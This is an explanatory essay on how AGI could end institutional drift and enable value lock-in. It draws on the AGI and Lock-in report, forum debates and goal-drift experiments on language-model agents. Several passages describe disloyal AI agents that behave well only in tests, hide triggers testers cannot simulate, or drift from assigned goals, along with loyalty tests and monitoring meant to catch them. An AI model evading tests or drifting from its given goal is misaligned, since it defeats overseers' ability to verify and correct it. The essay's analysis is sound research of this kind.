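# Institutional drift and how AGI could remove it as a check on lock-in

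## The claim, and why past institutions have not lasted

Institutional drift occurs when an institution's actual goals gradually move away from the ones its founders set. Parties, charities, churches and states have all drifted, often while keeping the same name. Others collapsed before they could drift. Together, drift and collapse have limited how long any one set of values could govern a society.

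Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, might lift that limit. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that it would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their claim has three parts, each conditional on AGI existing:

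- People could store a detailed specification of values far into the future without losing any of it.
- With enough investment, they could build institutions run by AI systems that pursue those values competently and faithfully, until something outside stops them or the values themselves call for a stop.
- If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years.

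The goal could be almost anything. The paper's examples include keeping civilisation's decisions democratic, enforcing a ban on certain weapons, and ensuring that people continue to revere a particular religion. The argument requires only AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence.

Rougher versions of the idea predate the 2022 report. Jess Riedel, a physicist, had started a report on it at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but left it unfinished. His informal version, Riedel (2021), *Value lock-in notes*, is from July 2021. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, relied on Riedel's notes in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) conceded that lock-in was one of the series' weak points, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. Lukas Finnveden, the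 2022 report's lead author, took over parts of Riedel's draft, and Carl Shulman supplied many of the ideas.

### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by a fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future. Many outcomes have a real chance of happening before a lock-in event, and only a much smaller set does afterwards. Human extinction is one such event. Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned with global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely ever to leave it. Lock-in need not be permanent, so a billion years of fixed values would qualify even if a meeting with an alien civilisation then ended them.

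In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had used "lock-in" differently, to mean that key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Whether something is locked in then depends on what the relevant actors are able to do, which is hard to judge when they are machines. Suppose an AI system guards a constitution and its makers gave it a settled dislike of amending the text. It is physically able to amend the text but never will, so it is unclear whether change is possible. The 2022 definition avoids this question because it requires only an estimate of how likely an amendment is. That estimate is meant to be more than a personal hunch. It is the probability that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, treating things like the weather as chance.

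The definition has the drawback, which they admit, of putting a dictator who rashly fixes his current opinions in the same class as a society that has reflected for centuries, remains open to argument, and is unlikely to change its mind, but only because it has already heard most of the arguments. Anyone who uses the term to mean something bad has to say so separately.

They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and devote just a few pages to whether anyone would want one or manage to agree on one. They do not say that stability would be possible as soon as AGI arrived. Of the three parts, storage and defence "seem solid" to them. They are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because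 a civilisation could achieve it by stagnating, giving up growth and new technology to avoid anything that might disturb its values. Setting alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible. They consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust, though they did not calculate either figure.

### Why governments fell

Past attempts to make institutions permanent have failed, but Finnveden and colleagues argue only that these failures are weak evidence about a future in which their causes are absent. The pharaoh Akhenaten, for example, suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and put up monuments, promising in their names that they would stand forever. After he died, the old religion gradually returned, and later Egyptians pulled down many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues examine four causes of instability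 in sovereign states and ask whether each would still operate in a world with AGI. They say that the four overlap and that the list is incomplete. A cause missing from the list could persist despite all the changes they describe.

Foreign intervention is the simplest of the four causes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading. Japan had all but given up guns during its isolation, and rearmed after an American fleet appeared in 1853. AGI does not remove this cause by itself. That would take a world government or something equally extensive, and the authors claim only that one would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it. Karnofsky, reviewing a similar list, also singled out competition between societies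 as the source of change that technology seems least likely to abolish.

New technology can favour new values. Farming let larger groups live close together, which rewarded hierarchy and probably made people more accepting of it, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect this effect to stop mattering at technological maturity, when nothing major is left to invent, or earlier if one coalition is already so dominant that no invention could help a powerless faction overtake it. Before either point, AGI would strengthen this effect, since they also expect it to greatly speed up technological and social change. They also acknowledge that an institution committed to holding power, obeying its people and leaving their opinions alone would have to give up one of the three if a new technology led those people to want it gone.

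Internal rebellion takes two forms in their account. In the first, people the state depends on, usually soldiers, join the revolt or stand aside. In Iran in 1979, the army declared itself neutral after months of mass protest, and the monarchy fell. In the second, rebels win even though the state's supporters stay loyal. AGI would prevent the first form if the guards and officials were AI systems aligned with the institution's goal, meaning that they pursue it competently and fail only by accident, never through sabotage. Preventing the second would require a very large gap in power between rulers and ruled. The authors also note that coups are not always a force for change, because some plotters act to stop a leader from changing things, as the men who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 tried to do.

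That leaves ageing and death, where the evidence is better and the experts disagree.

### Does succession change what a regime wants?

The economist Bryan Caplan called succession the key to the longevity of totalitarian regimes, in extracts from his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* on Econlib (2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to more or less normal lives and began to move the economy towards markets. Caplan argues that totalitarian states struggle to produce reliable heirs because they have to keep up with freer rivals, which exposes the heirs to demoralising news from outside. According to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Caplan has put the chance at 80% that an immortal Stalin would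 still be ruling Russia.

Anders Sandberg, their guest, disagreed. He had fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to political scientists' databases of national leaders, to estimate how factors such as age affect a leader's risk of losing power at any moment. When he removed the effect of ageing, authoritarian rulers' average time in office rose by four years, from about twelve. A dictator's risk of losing power starts high, drops as he disposes of his competitors, and then slowly climbs again. Ageing accounts for only part of that climb. Sandberg said that most dictators are brought down by other frightening people around them.

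Data on what happens after a dictator's death seem at first to support Sandberg. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor found that death in office rarely leads to a change of regime. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, they studied all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012 and found the regime intact the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after all other kinds of exit, including coups and civil wars. Five years after a leader's death, 76% of the regimes were still in power, according to the political science site Good Authority.

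But "intact" here means that the same group holds power under the same rules. By that standard, the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao, Caplan's two main examples of change, both survived intact. A study of regime survival therefore cannot settle an argument about what the surviving regimes went on to do. Sandberg's four-year figure similarly measures only how long a dictator stays in power. It is also an average, whereas lock-in would require only one unusually secure ruler, and the model assumes the ruler still has ambitious colleagues. His estimate is good evidence that curing ageing alone would not entrench the typical dictator, but it has little bearing on the claim that new leaders bring new goals.

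Ageing may already constrain rulers less than it once did. The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to the Oslo political scientist Jacob Nyrup. The possible explanations he considers include longer lives and better techniques for clinging to power. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI systems need not age at all, and that copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins. An institution run by them might therefore never have to hand over to an heir, or go through the slower turnover of generations that changes opinion in democracies.

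### Institutions that survived and changed

Most of this history is about governments that fell. The data set of Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) covers the 280 autocratic regimes in existence between 1946 and 2010, and they note that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. Such a change still checks lock-in because the old rulers lose power, even if nobody ends up freer. Drift is harder to count than the fall of a government because it doesn't happen on a particular date.

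The classic study is *Political Parties* (1911) by the German sociologist Robert Michels. He examined Europe's socialist parties and trade unions, above all the German Social Democrats, whose party he had belonged to. He chose them because if even organisations devoted to equality ended up under a few leaders, others surely would too. He argued that a mass party needs full-time officials, who come to control its money, newspapers and expertise, while ordinary members lack the time and knowledge to overrule them. Because the officials depend on the party for their livelihood, they start to protect the organisation at the expense of the revolution it was meant to bring about. In 1914, the German party's deputies, who had long denounced imperialist war, decided by 78 votes to 14 to back the government's war credits.

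Michels called this an iron law, which was too strong. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an exception, an American printers' union in which two organised parties had competed for office for decades. Michels's evidence is also a set of cases and does not establish a rate. His account is useful here because the mechanism it describes works entirely through the private interests of the staff.

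*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, statistically models the survival of more than 900 constitutions going back to 1789 and estimates their expected lifespan at about 19 years. Lifespan is an imperfect measure of drift. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, so a constitution may survive because people keep altering it rather than because they stay faithful to the original. A regime can also outlast its constitution, as the Soviet Communist Party did when it adopted new ones in 1936 and 1977 and stayed in power.

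Drift should be easier to identify in foundations, because the donor often writes down the purpose and cannot revise it after death. Albert Barnes, an American collector who died in 1951, directed that his paintings stay exactly where he had hung them, in a gallery outside Philadelphia. In 2004 a judge allowed the trustees, who said they were short of money, to move the collection into the city, though the new building reproduces his arrangement of the rooms. Henry Ford II left the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that its work showed little recognition of the capitalism that had paid for it. But the founding charter defined its purpose broadly as public welfare, so it is arguable whether the foundation had strayed from that purpose or only from the family's politics. Cases like these are known because they led to disputes, so they don't show how many foundations have kept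 to their donors' wishes.

Drift is common and sometimes quick, but it is much less clear that drift is what has prevented lock-in. No past institution held uncontested power over the whole world, so none reached the point where only drift could undo it, and the Third Reich did not last long enough to drift very far. The Soviet Union and China come closest to a test, since in each the party changed course while keeping power. But both had richer rivals in view the whole time, which Caplan says is part of why later leaders lost faith. This history doesn't show how fast a world state with no rivals would drift. It does suggest that unity and immortal leaders would not be enough to prevent drift, because a government that had both but still relied on human officials would have the problem Michels described.

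## How AI agents could hold an institution to its goal

Michels blamed drift on the private interests of an organisation's staff. Finnveden and colleagues consider what would happen if AI systems did all of an institution's essential work and cared only about its goal. They assume that developers already know how to build such systems. The institution would still have to preserve its goal for millions of years, apply it to a changing world, and make sure that its AI systems keep pursuing it.

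### Storing a goal in a mind

Written instructions cover only the cases their author thought of. Albert Barnes's trustees, for example, could not ask him whether he would rather move his paintings or risk the gallery's future. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which still influences people. Its authors did not record enough of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise.

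Later generations could put such questions to a digital mind. Founders could leave behind whole-brain emulations, which are working digital copies of their own minds. They could also train an AI system to understand what they wanted. The system would discuss borderline cases with them at length and keep a large store of data about them, which it could use to predict their views on new questions.

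Emulations would preserve human goals in great detail, but each copy of a person would care about its own happiness, so the copies could come into conflict. Their values could also drift for no good reason, as people's do. Finnveden and colleagues therefore concentrate on newly designed AI, which they also expect to arrive first. Its judgments would not have to match its founders' exactly. If the goal is to prevent the use of certain weapons, a few unexpected rulings on borderline cases may not matter as long as the system stops every flagrant violation. This approach would not suit some goals, such as a set of values that includes an objection to locking values in.

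### Keeping the data intact

Either kind of mind is a long string of bits, and hardware occasionally flips one by accident. The simplest form of error correction is to keep several copies of each bit and use the majority value. If errors are independent, the chance that most copies are wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies. More sophisticated codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage.

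Computing is harder to protect than storage because one wrong step can spoil all the later ones. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. In the simplest scheme, the machine splits a computation into steps, runs each step on several pieces of hardware, and passes the most common answer to the next step.

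If the computation has *w* operations and the machine performs each one *k* times, the chance that a given vote goes wrong shrinks roughly as *e*^(−*ck*), where *c* depends on the quality of the hardware. The chance of a mistake anywhere is then at most about *w* × *e*^(−*ck*). To hold that chance steady as *w* grows, *k* has to grow in proportion to log *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w* instead of *w*. Going from a million operations to a trillion therefore only about doubles the number of repetitions.

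Von Neumann's argument for this overhead was heuristic. According to *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986), Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it rigorously and showed that some computations cannot avoid the logarithmic factor. Pippenger proved that almost all functions need only a constant factor. The components must be fairly reliable to begin with, because the one that takes the vote can fail too. One scheme Pippenger analysed works only if each component is right more than about 90% of the time, a standard ordinary computer hardware easily meets.

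### A petabyte for a billion years

None of this shows how many copies a real archive would need. Trammell, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how much longer a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would have to be to keep the chance of an error over a billion years below 1%. In a December 2022 reply, Finnveden based an estimate on a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which he took from a programmers' forum. He assumed that the machine resets every copy of a bit to the majority value once a day. A billion years is about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, and a petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits.

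An unprotected bit would flip five or six times on average over that period. With three copies, the majority goes wrong only if two copies flip on the same day, before the machine can repair the first. There are three possible pairs, so if *p* is each copy's daily chance of flipping, the majority's daily chance of going wrong is about 3*p*². With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, and there are ten possible trios, so the chance is about 10*p*³.

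| Copies of each bit | Chance of a wrong majority on a given day | Chance that a given bit goes wrong in a billion years | Expected number of wrong bits in the petabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 99.6% | nearly all hit at least once |
| 3 | 3*p*² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 2 million |
| 5 | 10*p*³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³² | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.0001 |

With three copies, an error in any particular bit is extremely unlikely, but a petabyte has so many bits that about two million would still be wrong. With five copies, the chance of even one error is about 1 in 10,000.

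Voting among copies in the same building doesn't protect the data if an earthquake destroys the building or somebody erases the file. Finnveden added backups at other sites. He assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, which means a loss about once every three years, and that the institution notices the loss and restores the data within a day. The archive is lost only if every site fails on the same day. With four sites, the chance of that is 10⁻¹² per day, or about 30% over a billion years. A fifth site cuts the total to about 0.04%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

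On the same assumptions, a trillion years would take seven copies at six sites, or 42 times the storage. Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that gave up 96% of its storage to backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden agreed that protecting every bit this way would be a serious handicap, but said that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would take little storage.

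The calculation requires errors to be independent. That is reasonable for stray bit flips in memory, but an attacker or a design fault shared by all the machines could corrupt many copies at once. Finnveden and colleagues therefore claim only that, with redundancy, the remaining threats to the data are worldwide catastrophes and deliberate action. The data must also be discrete, because analog copies always differ slightly and so provide no exact value to restore. Almost all AI already runs on discrete numbers, so this requirement is easy to meet.

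The hardware also needs upkeep. A hard drive left alone for a billion years could lose its magnetism, and voting could not then recover the data. Gacs and Reif (1988) make a similar point about computation, that any stored information decays unless something actively maintains it. The archive therefore needs a working civilisation to supply electricity and replace old machines.

### Why intact data is not enough

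Error correction makes a computer run its program exactly as written, but if the program is an agent that learns, its goals can still change through learning. If a persuasive argument changes an agent's goal, the hardware has made no error to correct. Every backup machine running the same computation on the same input will arrive at the same new goal, so redundancy would preserve the drift.

If an AI system's goal were separate from the rest of its thinking, for instance as a fixed formula for scoring outcomes, the system could learn new facts without changing its goal. Human values seem instead to be spread across habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, all of which experience can change. If AGI turns out to be similar, Finnveden and colleagues think it would be hard to be confident that its values never shift. They propose designing the institution so that it can keep its goal even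 if some of its agents do not.

### A hard case

Suppose the founders set up an institution to enforce a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction. A thousand years later, a team of AI engineers designs an array of giant lasers that could push asteroids off a collision course with Earth but could also burn down a city. The founders' instructions don't mention such a device, and the AI inspector assigned to the project has to decide whether to allow it.

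If the inspector and every other agent relied on their own understanding of the ban, agents in different places might gradually acquire different values and end up in conflict. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour a central interpreter whose rulings all the other agents try to follow. The inspector then needs to predict fairly accurately what the interpreter would say, and to want to comply with it. Supervisors can check both of these more easily than whether the inspector shares a complicated set of values. When the inspector is unsure, as it is here, it asks the interpreter. Relying on one interpreter creates a single point of failure, so the institution might use several and have them settle their differences before they issue a ruling.

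To make the ruling, the interpreter starts up a fresh copy of the original judge. This copy has none of the last thousand years' experience, so it has had no chance to drift. It also knows nothing about the lasers, so its decision could depend on how it is briefed. For such an important question, the institution would start up many copies and brief them differently, perhaps telling some about the asteroids first and others about the burning city. The copies could also advise on how to brief further copies, and then compare their conclusions.

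Suppose most copies approve the array if they heard about the asteroids first, and most of the others reject it. The judges would agree that the order should not matter, so the split suggests the briefings are influencing the verdict. A majority vote would not solve this, because the result would depend on how many copies received each briefing. Voting removes random differences between judges, but it cannot reveal a mistake they all make.

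The institution could also have uninformed copies of the judge question the informed ones. If an uninformed copy hears a fair summary of the plan and is certain that the plan breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken, the informed judges may have drifted. But a summary that leaves out one crucial fact can make a good decision sound terrible. Finnveden and colleagues suggest either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a very high bar for objecting.

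If the judges still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose a worse but safe option, such as banning the lasers and ramming asteroids with heavy spacecraft. It could also train simple AI systems to recognise whatever argument had caused the trouble and keep it away from other agents, although critics doubt that a filter could catch every such argument. At the extreme, it could stop doing philosophy or stagnate altogether, but an institution that gave up new technology too early might not develop the means to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

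Suppose instead that the judges approve the array, on condition that it stays under guard. A guard that checks visitors does not need a long memory, so the institution can reset it every night to a saved state whose behaviour is known. Resets give an agent less time to drift. They also simplify testing, because testers need to cover only a day's worth of experience.

The engineers cannot work like this, because they would forget the project. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting with a trusted system, finding the smallest change that gives it the skills it needs, and testing the result. Copies that spend much less time on the subject would then have to approve every new design. These supervisors might not know whether each step was the best one, but they could block anything catastrophic.

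Firing the lasers might require a majority of several similar agents to agree. Some militaries likewise require two people to launch a nuclear weapon, so that one person acting strangely cannot do it alone. Majority voting works better for approving a plan than for writing one, because there are too many possible plans for most of the agents to propose the same one.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that many regimes are quite stable even though the people who work for them are far from sharing their goals. An institution that began with loyal AI agents would find it easier to keep to its goal, provided it could tell when one stopped being loyal.

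### Testing loyalty

The most direct test is to put a copy of an agent in a simulation. If the agent is a guard, testers might show the copy a colleague who seems to be planning to aim the lasers at a city, and see whether it reports the colleague. They would focus on crises and other high-stakes situations, and save the most expensive tests for agents that seemed suspicious in cheaper ones.

A disloyal agent might try to tell tests from real situations and behave well only in tests. Finnveden and colleagues expect the testers to be able to prevent this, because they would usually be at least as capable as the agent and so would notice anything that gave the simulation away. That reasoning doesn't hold if the agent is more capable than the testers. An institution could avoid this problem by never improving its AI. Alternatively, it could improve the AI in small steps and have several testers,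 with more combined computing power, check each decision of a slightly stronger system.

Testers cannot simulate everything, however. A disloyal agent could decide to behave well until it saw the prime factors of a certain enormous number. It could quickly recognise the factors by multiplying them, but testers who could not find the factors could not include them in a test. More ordinary events, such as a crisis that develops over decades, might cost too much to simulate. The institution could supervise an agent closely whenever the agent encountered a situation that nobody had been able to test.

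Supervisors could also look inside the agent. They can record every step of a digital mind's computation, but they need good interpretability tools to understand the recording. With such tools, they could see whether the agent was trying to work out if it was in a test, which would be a warning sign. They might also be able to convince it that the situation was real by altering its beliefs, or search directly for its goals. The case for loyalty testing depends heavily on these tools, because behaviour in simulations cannot show what an agent would do in a situation that nobody can simulate.

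A supervisor who reads an agent's thoughts takes a risk, because an argument that changed the agent's goals might also change the supervisor's. To reduce this risk, the institution could have many supervisors each examine a small part of the agent's mind, or it could monitor only the parts that would show a change of goal, without exposing the supervisor to the reasons for it. If a few testers suspected that the others had drifted, they could raise the alarm, and the institution would reset the agent and all the testers. Given these options, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

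Finnveden and colleagues also warn that such an institution could be a moral catastrophe. AI systems might be moral patients, meaning that their interests matter morally for their own sake, and some of these methods, including frequent resets and certain tests, would be seriously wrong if used on human minds. AI minds could be so different from ours that the same treatment would not harm them, and it might be possible to design them that way. They leave this question open but study the methods anyway, partly because people without these scruples might use them.

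### An AGI-enforced constitution

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a compact version of the design. He imagines that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It could do so in four steps:

- Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
- Give the AGI the power to enforce it, either by letting it run the country or by building military and police AI systems that obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
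- Store the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places.
- Reload the original AGI from time to time, to check that the systems enforcing the constitution have kept their goals as they learn.

MacAskill adds that two countries could use much the same method to make a treaty binding. Each would have to verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty, which would require better interpretability tools.

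He compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. But Madison and Hamilton, who both helped frame the Constitution in 1787, disagreed about its meaning by 1791. That year, Madison told the House of Representatives that Congress had no power to charter a national bank, and Hamilton persuaded President Washington that it did. In 1816, as president, Madison signed the charter of a second national bank. By then he thought that long practice and public acceptance had settled the constitutional question. The Madison of 1791, if reloaded in 1816, might well have concluded that the later Madison had drifted.

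## Whether AI agents would keep their goals

Madison changed his mind about a national bank over 25 years of ordinary political experience. An AI agent that keeps learning might change in the same way, even if its hardware never fails and nobody tampers with it.

### Immortality is not enough

The economist Robin Hanson (2022) argued in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, that immortality does not make values stable. MacAskill had argued that AGI could make values permanent, partly because people can copy software exactly and it can last indefinitely. Hanson replied that firms, clubs, cities and nations can also outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly, and that people change their values within a single lifetime. He said that software can last forever too, but its values often change and it "consistently rots".

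Finnveden and colleagues cite Hanson's post without answering it directly, but their proposals address some of his examples. A firm's values change partly because new people with their own interests take it over. Loyal AI staff would have no such interests and would never need to retire. The institution could also restart the original AI judge, while a firm can't consult its founder as he was when he set it up.

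People can restore an old program exactly, but it may still fail to run because the systems around it have changed. Similarly, an AI judge restored after a thousand years would have to learn about the present before it could rule on anything. Most goals also depend on other concepts, and Finnveden and colleagues think that shifts in those concepts would be especially hard to handle. For instance, a ban on weapons depends on what counts as a weapon. If technology changes so much that the old category no longer fits, restoring the judge would bring back the original goal but not settle how to apply it. Peter de Blanc named this problem an ontological crisis in 2011.

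Finnveden and colleagues also question whether human value change is a good guide to AI. People's values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Evolution probably favoured many of these shifts, because humans pursue rough substitutes for reproduction, and the most useful substitutes vary with age and circumstances. If training made an AI system aim at almost exactly what its developers rewarded, it is much less clear why training would also favour changes of goal. This reasoning depends on developers understanding how training forms goals. It also doesn't rule out an AI changing its goals in response to new arguments, which any agent that keeps learning will meet.

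Hanson doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning doesn't change, but the safeguards in the report don't require such a module. His examples show that an institution can last a long time without keeping its values. But they are weaker evidence about an institution that can restore and question its earlier decision-makers, which no firm or city has been able to do.

### If alignment fails

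The safeguards also assume that developers can give an AI system the intended goal in the first place. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody knew how to do this reliably, and they cited several arguments that the problem could be very difficult. They think lock-in requires only an easier version of it, for three reasons:

- Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align a system much more capable than its makers.
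- A dominant institution could ban unaligned systems. Its own AI would not have to compete with them, so it could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying one system's thinking in great detail before relying on it.
- The match could be imperfect. Founders who leave the future to their descendants face an imperfect transfer of values in every generation. If they hand over to a lasting AI system that mostly shares their values, they face only one.

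Finnveden and colleagues think this version of the alignment problem can probably be solved with enough time and investment, but time may be scarce. An institution can ignore competitors only once it is dominant. If it uses AGI to become dominant, it has to align that AGI while it still has rivals, when slow methods could let one of them overtake it. Finnveden and colleagues also warn that if AGI is widely deployed before anyone solves alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards.

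Michael Plant, a philosopher, commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that the report was in tension with the usual warnings about AI. Pessimists say that people will fail to align AI, while the report describes the dangers of what people could do if they succeeded. Finnveden answered that pessimists tend to agree that alignment is possible with enough time and effort. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Yudkowsky fears that people will have to succeed on the first critical try without that textbook.

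If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to eventually rule the world. That would defeat the founders' plan, but it wouldn't bring back the human institutions whose drift used to limit lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues don't discuss whether misaligned rulers could keep their own goals stable. Such rulers might want to use backups, resets and loyalty tests to do so. But they would also have to know how to give a successor a chosen goal, which their human makers had evidently not worked out.

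### A mistake that every copy makes

In October 2022, the computer scientist Wei Dai raised a different objection in the same forum discussion. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. It produces "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. The argument exploits a reasoning flaw common in the civilisation, and the new design is really optimised for something else. The civilisation switches to it and abandons its founding goal without noticing.

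Voting would not prevent this, because the judges' errors are not independent. If each of five judges had an independent 10% chance of accepting a bad argument, the chance that at least three would accept it is about 0.9%, and adding judges would lower it further. But if there is a 10% chance that the argument exploits a flaw all five share, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, and adding judges with the same flaw would not help.

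Resetting the judges would not help either. A reset removes what an agent has learned, but this flaw was already in the saved state, so the restored agent would accept the argument as soon as it heard it. Uninformed copies would probably miss the problem too, because they would hear that the new design gives twice the pleasure for the same resources. That breaks no rule they care about, and nobody in the civilisation would know that this claim was false.

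Dai considered whether the civilisation could avoid the problem by locking in a specific design of hedonium instead of the general theory. That design might be flawed or highly inefficient, and the agents could still make mistakes about how to produce more of it. For example, an unsound argument might persuade them to bargain with distant civilisations they can never contact (acausal trade). Dai hopes that people will one day understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI without such flaws, but he said he didn't know how to argue that this is feasible.

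Finnveden broadly agreed. He thought all reasonable civilisations should want to keep thinking about their values, and that it was an open question how reliably this would lead them to correct answers. The report claims only that such civilisations could remove sources of instability other than this thinking. His best guess was that a competent civilisation aiming for correct answers would probably find them, since it could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many different people or AI systems review each argument. Differences in the reviewers' design should matter more than their number for catching a shared flaw, because copies of one system all have the same weaknesses. Finnveden was more pessimistic about civilisations strongly attached to their current views, as many institutions built for lock-in would be.

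Successful inquiry could also undermine lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues say that institutions which think ambitiously about philosophy might all end up behaving much the same way, perhaps because there are moral facts to discover. In that case, founders who wanted to preserve their chosen goal would have to make the institution refuse some kinds of inquiry.

Prohibiting reflection is also their fallback against dangerous arguments, since it could preserve a value system that would not survive reflection. Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter that reliably blocks every argument exploiting a flaw in their own reasoning. Finnveden suggested an "unreasonably conservative" approach in which most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would develop technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea.

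Dai also questioned whether an institution could stop philosophy while continuing to develop technology, since engineers often have to answer philosophical questions, such as how to use an invention safely. In the asteroid laser example, the inspector can use physics to work out what the lasers would do to a city, but not whether the founders would have counted them as a banned weapon. An institution that blocked all such questions would also have to give up a good deal of engineering.

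Lock-in could mean losing an enormous amount of value. Dai asked why it would matter that lock-in was feasible if the only feasible method lost 99% of the universe's potential value. The figure was hypothetical, and he added that his criticism might be unfair, because he already thought lock-in feasible for anyone willing to accept extreme losses.

How much the founders would lose by banning inquiry depends on what they want. People who want to fill the universe with happiness could lose nearly everything if a ban left them with a poor design, but people who want a particular religion revered forever might lose very little by their own standards. The shared-flaw objection is therefore much stronger against ambitious goals that require new discoveries than against simple goals that a stagnant society could satisfy.

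### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have started to measure drift in agents built from language models. The experiments last for dozens of steps, and the agents get their goals from written instructions, whereas the institution in the report would train its agents to have a goal. The results are better evidence of how drift can happen than of how often it would happen in such an institution.

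Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then exposed it to news and emails that favoured the other goal but never directly ordered it to change its own. A drift score of 0 meant the agent served its goal as well as it did without pressure, and 1 meant complete drift.

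All four models drifted to some degree. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most, scoring above 0.9. Drift fell sharply when the instructions told the agents to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other one.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profits temporarily as a means to the larger goal of cutting emissions, then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments) long, although it sometimes failed to sell all of the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Even though Claude made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, its true rate of such errors could be as high as about one run in 80, at the usual 95% confidence level. An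 institution meant to last a million years would need other safeguards against failures that frequent.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-chasing phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of these examples. This suggests that the agents were imitating the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, resets should work well against this kind of drift because they erase the pattern.

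A reset agent may still relearn the pattern from the record it reads to catch up. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models released in 2025, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure to abandon profit. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its behaviour and generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal. In the longest test, which involved a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps.

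An agent's record of its own earlier actions can have the same effect. When Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructions from making profit to reducing emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Most other models, including the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, switched to the new goal.

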